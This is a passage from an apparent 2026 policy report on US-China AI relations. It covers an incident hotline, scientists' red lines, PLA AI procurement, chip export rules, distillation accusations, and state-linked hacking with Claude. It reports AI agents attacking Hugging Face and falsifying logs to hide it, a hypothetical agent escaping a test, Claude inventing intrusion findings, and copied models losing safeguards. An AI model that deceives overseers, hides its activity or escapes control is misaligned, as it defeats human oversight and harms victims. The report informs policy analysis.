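The United States and China have agreed to build the channel, but it is not known to be working. Bessent said each country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is no public record of either side using it, though they may have made progress in private.

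### The scientists' meetings

Scientists from the two countries have reached much more detailed agreements than their governments have. Their best-known forum is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China.

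In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
2. take actions that unduly increase its own power
3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
4. carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself
5. mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines

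In Venice that September, participants recommended that each country set up an AI safety authority, and that these authorities cooperate on registering models, reporting incidents and planning for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group asked governments to set red lines that others could verify.

The governments' September 2026 agreement includes one part of the Venice proposal, the reporting of incidents, but this doesn't show that the scientists brought it about. Hotlines are an old idea in diplomacy, and officials hardly needed a scientific statement to think of one for AI after the attack on Hugging Face, which Bessent discussed when he explained the talks. The governments left out the parts of the Venice proposal that would restrict or expose their companies' work.

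Yao and the cabinet adviser Xue Lan have both taken part in the dialogues and are leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association. Through them, arguments made in Venice can reach officials in Beijing, though nobody can show which ones changed a policy.

A separate dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University has dealt with military AI since 2019. Its participants had years to discuss nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi met in Lima, so the dialogue may plausibly have influenced the nuclear commitment. But American diplomats had also been asking China for such a commitment, and the public record does not distinguish their influence from the dialogue's.

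### From a company's alarm to a foreign government

Suppose an agent belonging to an American company escapes from a test and, without anyone intending it, shuts down a hospital's computers in China. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives an accident of this kind as an example of what the channel would probably cover, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A useful warning has to get through several steps:

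1. The company notices that its agent is responsible.
2. It tells its own government.
3. Officials decide that the incident is serious enough to report.
4. They send Beijing enough detail to find and stop the agent.
5. Chinese officials believe them.

If all this happens within hours, the hospital can disconnect the right machines, and Beijing is less likely to retaliate for what looks like an American attack. A channel is useful mainly because it gives each side a known person to call and lets a government admit an accident before the other side concludes it was deliberate.

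Each of the steps can fail. Companies may find out late, as OpenAI did in July. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report for a week. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

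Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and hire technical staff. He suggested that the channel cover cases in which an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would include many break-ins that do no damage. Chan would limit it to serious physical or economic harm, which might rule out reporting a break-in until the damage is done. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should be reported quickly to both leaders.

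Even if the two countries solved all these problems, they might still be unable to tell whether a warning was honest. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could blame a runaway agent, and the victim could not disprove this without access to the AI company's records. A government could also stay silent about an incident that embarrassed its leading AI company, and the other side would not know that it had missed a warning.

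The United States and the Soviet Union faced an easier version of this problem in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, but a break-in by an AI agent can look like ordinary hacking. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty about AI, but they would see the models and security flaws that each country most wants to hide. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

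China may also refuse to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreed incident channel would make refusing more awkward, but China could still refuse.

Bessent gave Beijing another reason for doubt when he said, in the interview about military AI, that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier, and Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal. A channel for the two governments to warn each other about their own models works only if both accept that their own models can go wrong.

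### Whether talks replace restraint

Supporters of the talks argue that a disaster between two armed rivals is most likely to start with a misunderstanding, and that even modest contact makes one less likely. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks dialogue can help both governments understand what advanced AI might do and build some confidence between them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considers a conversation about risk the most realistic first goal. The game model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute supports the case for talks in theory, since evidence about real incidents could persuade the trailing country to stop rushing.

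The argument against the talks is that they let leaders look responsible while they race. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI as it was, and after the November one, Bessent said America "must stay ahead". Xi spoke of human control at both summits, but neither he nor Trump is known to have offered to delay a model or give up a weapon. Leaders who face demands for a pause can point to the talks instead. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, and opponents of a pause in Congress could argue that Trump and Xi are already dealing with the matter.

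There is little sign that either government was close to restraint before the talks began, which weakens this objection. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, and Beijing had dismissed the American calls for one. The talks have therefore probably displaced very little so far, though they could do more harm later if pressure for binding limits grows and the governments respond by pointing to an unused hotline. McGuire suspects that the September results are close to the most the relationship allows. China is near enough to the frontier to think it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to give anything away.

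The link to trade also both helps the AI talks and puts them at risk. Bessent and He meet often, so AI has a regular place on the agenda, which it lacked after Geneva. But they are economic officials with tariffs and farm purchases to settle, and either government could suspend the AI talks in a dispute about something else. The talks passed a small test in November, when Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing protested, but Xi still told Trump that their countries should work together on AI safety.

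## The Chinese military: what it buys and what it says about control

If Trump and Xi did agree in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) will have to reconcile that promise with its plans to rebuild itself around AI. In 2023 and 2024, the PLA published thousands of requests for products that might help it do so. Its researchers have also written about the risks, mostly the risk that software will fail in battle.

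### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in three stages. Mechanisation brings in advanced machinery, informatisation adds networks and data, and intelligentisation adds AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA is working on the last two together.

The PLA calls fighting with such a force "intelligentised warfare". PLA doctrine holds that the side with better information wins. Chinese commanders would use AI to find the points an enemy's forces depend on, such as communication networks, sensors and command systems, then strike them to paralyse the enemy.

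Suppose a foreign warship approaches Taiwan. A satellite photographs it and a drone picks up its radio signals. Software matches the picture and the signals to the same ship, predicts its course and suggests which missile unit should fire. An officer can still decide whether to attack.

Many armies want software that advises commanders. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA has an additional reason: it does not trust its officers' decisions. That makes a rule requiring human approval less reassuring, because an officer may be reluctant to overrule software that his superiors bought to make up for his poor judgement.

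### What the army asked for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders (public requests for bids) that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They picked them out with keywords and an OpenAI model, then read a large subset themselves. These are some of the requests they describe:

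| Task | What PLA units wanted |
|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Live translation of English audio and video; software that combines sonar, satellite and other data to find ships and submarines |
| Decision support | Forecasts of unrest and political tension from news and social media; planning advice for commanders |
| Drones and swarms | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles; data links within swarms |
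| Information operations | A deepfake system that collects material in at least ten languages; simulations of how opinions spread through online networks |

Many requests concerned the sea, especially detecting submarines, where the United States has an advantage that could matter in a war over Taiwan. Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike.

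This evidence does not show that the PLA leaves the decision to fire to humans. The researchers found no tenders for major weapons systems, which the army presumably buys in other ways, and their data does not cover secret programmes. They also set aside most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies.

A tender also shows only what a unit wanted. In November 2024, for example, the PLA asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone had supplied them (Taipei Times, 2025). Many of the tenders in CSET's sample had small budgets, and the deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was running experiments it half expected to fail. The tenders are no longer online, and CSET withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so outsiders cannot easily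 check its interpretation.

The totals depend heavily on what counts as AI. CSET included virtual reality, data collection and smart manufacturing. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searched over 850,000 procurement records since 2020 for two Chinese words meaning roughly "smart" and "intelligent", and found 1,617 tenders. Neither total measures how much AI the army uses.

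### Who won the contracts

Award notices are better evidence because they show that the army chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) analysed 2,857 of them from the same two years. The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, a tiny share of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Awards between May and December rose by about a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024.

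State-owned companies won the most valuable contracts, worth $747,000 on average. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and command systems, led with 90 contracts. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions, and these were worth $170,000 on average. iFlytek Digital won the most of them, with 20, including one for translating speech and another for a decision-support system. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that some of these companies almost certainly have undeclared ties to the state.

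Xi has long pressed civilian companies and universities to help the military, a policy known as military-civil fusion. The policy may deserve less credit than it gets, because private suppliers are not new. In an earlier study of 273 companies that supplied AI equipment to the PLA, CSET found that most were private and founded after 2010. Among universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public contracts in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The work included a maritime "kill web", a network that links sensors to weapons, and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

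### Tenders that name DeepSeek

The PLA has also asked for particular commercial models. Over about six months in 2025, it published dozens of notices for tools based on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters found only a dozen tenders that referred to DeepSeek, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen.

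Some of the tasks are ordinary office work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a unit's August 2025 request for a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Other units asked for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and for a model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province sought a DeepSeek-compatible cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice of 10 July that uses the same two phrases and may belong to the same project. IANS also mentions an October 2024 request to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network.

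Patent applications provide similarly limited evidence, since the PLA may never have built the inventions they describe. In December 2024, a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on training a military language model with satellite images, intercepted signals, reports from human sources and other intelligence. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and defence industry have "very likely" adapted foreign and Chinese models. A Reuters review in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that some researchers trained their systems on the outputs of American models.

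The boldest claims about Chinese military AI come from organisations with something to promote. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that carries out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. It ran on DeepSeek, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), and Communist Party officials praised it in press statements. DeepSeek had released R1 the month before, so the builders had little time to make the vehicle depend on that model. Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. International Business Times UK reports that Reuters could not confirm this, and the figure doesn't measure the quality of the assessments.

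### Accusations and denials

DeepSeek's model weights are public, so an army unit or its contractor can install them without telling the company. Military use of the models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek helped. But the tenders show the limits of DeepSeek's new safety policy, since a Chinese unit had already asked for a DeepSeek model to practise attacks with.

The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China make a more serious accusation against Zhipu in a joint report of 20 November 2026, which has an annex on the company and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. According to IANS, the committees found that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. From this they concluded, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit have a channel to each other,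 but they did not report what the visitors discussed.

The claim is hard to check from outside. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees drew on classified briefings as well as hearings and agency advisories. The committees wanted to warn American companies off Chinese models, but they did not claim to have found a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. Visits to an office could mean anything from a sales meeting to joint work on hacking tools.

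When the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on an export blacklist in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation, the company said the decision had no factual basis. Alibaba denied a claim from a White House memo, reported in November 2025, that it was helping the PLA against American targets. The robot maker Unitree, whose robot dogs have appeared with weapons in Chinese military drills, did not respond when Reuters asked about its work for the PLA.

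### What military researchers worry about

Chinese military researchers have published mixed opinions of DeepSeek. Its supporters include experts at the National University of Defense Technology and at an aircraft design institute. They value it because it runs on Chinese chips and needs little computing power, so a drone could keep working after an enemy jams its connection. Some of their figures are doubtful. One article puts DeepSeek at about an eighth the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size.

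Other researchers, and some of the supporters, have reservations. The Jamestown Foundation found these in their articles:

- Models sometimes produce unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.
- Response times fluctuate, and results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress.
- Researchers have tested the models on samples too small to support firm conclusions.
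- An enemy could manipulate partly open software or extract data from it.
- Nobody can follow a "black-box" chain of decisions, which could erode human oversight and make it unclear who is responsible for a killing.

The first of these comes from experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy, who attribute it to DeepSeek's V3. They consider V3 more suitable than R1 for small vehicles because it is more compact. This is puzzling, since DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full models are the same size. They may have meant smaller models derived from these. Their worry that a model might recommend too much force is more specific than most of what Chinese officials have said about military AI.

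The last one is closest to the Western warnings about loss of control, because a commander who cannot follow a machine's reasoning may have the formal power to stop it without knowing when to use it. But the researchers describe an opaque tool. In the articles that Jamestown surveyed, they do not discuss a model that hides its abilities, copies itself or resists shutdown. Those articles date from 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so military authors may have different worries now.

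Some of the proposed remedies also suggest a narrower concern. They include checking models at several institutions, adding watermarks to trace them, and strengthening login procedures. These measures would help against spies and saboteurs but would do little about an untampered model that picks the wrong target. The institutions behind these proposals also call for military-grade testing and for safeguards that preserve human authority.

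These articles give little attention to escalation, the danger that a machine's error starts or widens a war. Americans make most of the detailed arguments about it. Probasco and colleagues point out that the PLA wants software to interpret world events from news and social media. If Washington moved ships to deter an attack and the software mistook this for preparation to attack, Chinese leaders might respond to a threat that did not exist. Aggressive target assignments could also cause escalation on the battlefield, but the Chinese authors treat them as a fault in the model.

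Party control is easier to see in what the army buys. Several units wanted tools to recover deleted data from phones, detect the use of VPNs (which get around China's internet censorship) or score people by the risky websites they had registered on. It is often unclear whom they meant to monitor, but in at least some cases their own soldiers are the most likely targets. Supporters of DeepSeek praise it as "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning freedom from foreign technology. So the army does worry about control, but mainly about unreliable software, disloyal people and foreign suppliers. These writings show little sign of a fear of runaway AI, which would be a better basis for talks with the United States if both sides shared it.

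### Is any of this unusual?

Most of what China's military is buying resembles what the US and other militaries already use. The US military uses the Maven Smart System to support decisions, Israel has the targeting systems Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine has Delta. The Pentagon also buys commercial models, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The maximum value of any three of those contracts is more than the total in the two years of Chinese award notices that CSET studied. The comparison is rough, because the American figures are upper limits and the Chinese ones leave out secret contracts. Still, it suggests that China's army is not unusual in turning to its country's leading AI companies.

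One unusual request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, which means deceiving people in the army's own country. The surveillance tenders also stand out because they go far beyond what outsiders normally count as military intelligence.

The other difference is in the published rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive told commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase is vague and does not require a person to approve every strike, but American legislators and journalists can quote it when they ask about a particular weapon. The PLA is not known to have published an equivalent, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions a Chinese officer has to make himself.

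## Chips, copied models and espionage: China's use of American AI

Much of China's AI depends on American technology. Chinese developers train models on American chips, often in rented data centres abroad. American companies accuse several of these developers of also training on the answers of American models. Hackers in China have used American AI services to break into computers. In 2026 the United States tried to cut off this access while negotiating with Beijing about AI safety.

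### Renting chips that China cannot buy

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of calculations, and the American company Nvidia designs the chips that Chinese developers most want for the job. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A laboratory with fewer good chips can still train models, but it has to make them smaller, try fewer ideas or wait longer for each result.

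For several years, companies based in China seemed to have a legal way around the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-east Asia, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres would supply about 24 percent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31 percent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

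On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against this practice, and the rule took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

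Data centres that share work count as one. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in each of three linked data centres in Malaysia, each centre is below the limit, but together they provide about 24 million units, twice the limit. The rule also covers chips already installed in foreign data centres. Operators with such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), and they cannot avoid the rule by training a model themselves and giving it to the Chinese company.

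The rule may not survive a court challenge. The law firm WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to tell companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had lobbied for a new law that would let it regulate such rentals. The House approved a version of that law in January, but Congress has not passed it. The bureau now holds that these rentals have been illegal since 2023.

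Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* said the government had rushed the rule, which contains drafting errors.

### How Chinese companies adapt

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba warned that it might have to change some plans for data centres abroad. Lenders have also become cautious. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans totalling $7.8 billion, for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, face delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders. Bloomberg had not heard of any cancelled deal.

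One way to adapt is to use Chinese chips. Alibaba designs its own, and in September its chief executive called the newest one the most powerful in China. The company's capital spending rose by 60 percent in the July–September quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), mostly because of AI infrastructure. Chinese chips will have to replace purchased chips as well as rented ones, because Nvidia says it is no longer shipping its H200 to China, although the Trump administration had approved some sales.

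Companies can also look for gaps in the rule. Analysts say these companies may still lease data centres inside the United States, and the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app.

Some Chinese companies may already have had better chips than the controls were supposed to allow. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States bans exports of those chips to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

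### Distillation in a small example

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of another company's computing power. Suppose someone asks a strong model how long a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. The model answers that 20 minutes to 10:00, an hour to 11:00 and 15 more minutes add up to 95 minutes. A developer saves the question and answer and trains a weaker model to write the same text.

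The weaker model learns almost nothing from one such example, but after a million of them on many subjects, it tends to break up new problems the way the stronger model does. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the method, compares the two models to a teacher and a student. The student gets only the teacher's answers, not its parameters, so distillation is different from stealing the model. Worked steps teach the student more than final answers alone, so American companies try to hide their models' full reasoning.

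Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of service.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made similar accusations against three Chinese developers, with figures. The company does not sell access to its model Claude in China, and it said the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it accused seven laboratories of further campaigns, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). These are the figures it gave for four developers:

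| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods; account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Account and network data; timing that matched the company's product plans |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million (May to July 2026) | "High confidence", with less detail on how it identified the company |

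DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1 percent of the February total. Alibaba's alleged campaign was nine times as large as all three combined.

The White House made the same complaint in an April memo, accusing China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3 (AFP, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use, so the official presumably meant a publicly available model.

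On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American AI models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the agencies' advisory, which lists the models each company allegedly copied. The agencies wrote that the campaigns had gone on since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that Beijing had ordered them.

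They also advised American companies to secretly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. An ordinary customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing it.

### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic can see who sends requests to Claude, from where and in what pattern. It says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers might also switch quickly, but few send millions of similar requests through networks of false accounts. Anthropic says other companies observed the same actors on their own services.

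The underlying records are not public, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's interpretation. Anthropic also has a harder time knowing what a developer did with Claude's answers. It says Alibaba used them to train three versions of its Qwen model. Anthropic may have learned something about this from the requests, since it says Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build their training systems.

The September report also contains an accusation about privacy. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on the replies. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. This would give customers in Europe and America their own reason to object.

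DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them, and none of the six companies in the September advisory answered requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that China also spoke of "unfounded accusations" and called distillation a common industry technique. Beijing has threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses the issue to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

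China has a point that distillation is common practice. The American start-up Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, though, and developers widely accept the distillation of open models. The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* adds that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded millions of books. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral case but does not rebut the claim about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

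It is not settled whether distillation is theft. Legal specialists cited in Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* doubt that a model's answers are intellectual property in the way a book is. American companies could sue for breach of their terms of service, but they would struggle to gather evidence if the requests went through middlemen abroad. Bessent has threatened sanctions, while Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies warned in July against sweeping restrictions on a useful technique.

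### How much copying could explain

American officials make the strongest claim in a September advisory, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They also criticize DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model because it leaves out the cost of data gained through distillation.

Others think copying matters less. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, says it may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances. His view carries some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies making the accusations. Charles O'Neill of Baseten also calls the claims exaggerated, but Baseten sells access to Chinese models.

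Distillation cannot fully explain Chinese models' abilities, because the model being trained must already be capable. A developer must design it, train it on a large body of text and find the computing power. Distillation can supply high-quality practice material for reasoning, coding and work as an agent, the skills the alleged campaigns targeted. Anthropic reports that in its own experiments a model improved significantly with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

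CAISI's test results fit a mixed explanation, since GLM-5.2 came close to the best American models on public questions but fell far behind on a private test. A model trained to imitate another model on familiar tasks might show this pattern, though other explanations are possible.

Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued in the April memo that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation. If he is right, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen once the blocking works. It had not clearly widened by the autumn of 2026, when the usual estimates still put Chinese models four to eight months behind. But the copying had apparently grown too, so this isn't yet a fair test of his argument.

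The accusations also raise doubts about chip controls, because limiting Chinese companies' chips achieves less if they can copy abilities over an ordinary internet connection. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips, and that Chinese successes look like evidence against the controls only because people overlook the copying. A shortage of chips can give a company more reason to copy while also limiting its capacity to use what it copies.

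### Whether the safeguards get lost

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a copied model gains abilities from the original but not its safeguards. In February, Anthropic wrote that such models were "unlikely" to keep the safeguards. By September, it said the safeguards "do not transfer".

A model trained on Claude's answers will probably lack some of Claude's safeguards. If a developer sends Claude 100,000 programming tasks and none concerns weapons, Claude refuses none of them, so the student model sees 100,000 examples of skilled help and no refusals. Some of Claude's protection also comes from separate software that checks requests and answers, which the developer doesn't get by collecting answers.

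Anthropic reports that a distilled model can become more useful for dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. Models, like people, may be able to apply better general reasoning to any subject. The September report does not give the details that others would need to check the claim.

Even if copying a model does not transfer its safeguards, a developer can add its own, as DeepSeek apparently did between the April and August versions of V4 Pro. A developer that skips safety training will produce an unsafe model whether or not it copied anything, so the poor test results of some Chinese models do not show that copying caused their weaknesses. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to train the same model with and without another model's answers and compare how often each version refuses harmful requests.

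The claim is plausible, but it overstates how much distillation is to blame, and it matters less for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove anyway.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign, which the company had detected that September. It named the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

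Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. That figure measures the amount of work, not its importance. People still controlled the campaign because they chose the targets and decided when to go further, stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work.

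Chinese officials rejected the accusation and said that China opposes hacking. Some independent security researchers were sceptical because the attribution relied on Anthropic's word. The company had published none of the technical traces that would let defenders look for the same hackers or check who they were. Several researchers also doubted that attackers could get so much more out of Claude than the researchers themselves could. The low success rate partly supports this doubt, though one successful break-in may be enough for espionage.

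Anthropic has since partly answered this criticism by including technical traces for several other groups in its September 2026 report. That report also attributes the 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, a weaker claim than the original. It says the hackers' methods have now spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals.

### Chinese groups in the threat reports of 2026

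The main Chinese case in Anthropic's September report is a group it calls GTG-10007, whose members probably live in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign government agencies, and had Claude search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

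Anthropic calls this espionage, and part of it looks like work for a state. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule, gathering public material from sources that included American military and government websites, and another program turned the results into something like intelligence reports. But Anthropic also says the group's hands-on break-ins were all against victims inside China, which is strange for Chinese state spies. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in the same report that the group retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in South-east Asia, unless an automated process retrieved them. The group may have been contractors, or students building a portfolio to sell. The published account does not identify a government client.

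In September, Google described a more familiar kind of spying by a Chinese group known as UNC6508. The group steals AI research and other intellectual property from universities, medical institutions and defence organisations in North America, according to the Israeli news site ynet. It also installs open-weight models on its victims' cloud accounts, which gives it free computing power and hides its requests from AI companies.

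Anthropic also found a case that did not involve the Chinese state, in which a Chinese app studio used Claude to run over 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps. In two weeks, these personalities talked to at least 25,000 people, who believed they were meeting humans.

### Rivalry and safety cooperation

These disputes make cooperation on safety harder. To compare test methods, American and Chinese engineers would have to discuss what their models can do and where the safeguards fail, and American companies have reason to fear that Chinese colleagues would use that information to copy the models. Beijing hears warnings about dangerous AI from the same companies that want to cut off its chips. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two governments' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Analysts warn that Chinese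 retaliation over computing power could damage the truce, and the AI talks depend on the same negotiators.

Supporters of pressure answer that China has no reason to accept limits while it expects to catch up. On this view, which is close to Amodei's, scarce chips give Beijing a motive to negotiate and American companies time to be careful. There is no sign yet that Beijing is more willing to negotiate. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, and neither is known to have offered any restraint in return for relief.

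The misuse cases are a better argument for cooperation. By Anthropic's account, GTG-10007 used an American model to break into Chinese organisations. Beijing would have wanted to know about that, and Anthropic had the records. Both countries also have reason to cooperate on copied models if these really lose their safeguards. Chinese hospitals and banks would then be as exposed as American ones, and probably more so, because many Chinese businesses run Chinese models.

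Both governments could therefore exchange warnings about criminals and runaway agents without trusting each other on chips. They agreed to roughly this in September. Joint testing of new models would be much harder because it would expose what each side accuses the other of trying to take or withhold.

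## Iran: AI in war and under sanctions

Iran has been at war with the United States and Israel since late February 2026, with a fragile truce since early April. Iranian hackers use American AI models against the United States. Iran's own AI programme is modest, and air strikes damaged an important part of it. Foreign models have helped Iranian groups work faster and write better English, but nobody has yet shown that AI enabled an attack they could not have carried out otherwise.

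### A platform that works offline

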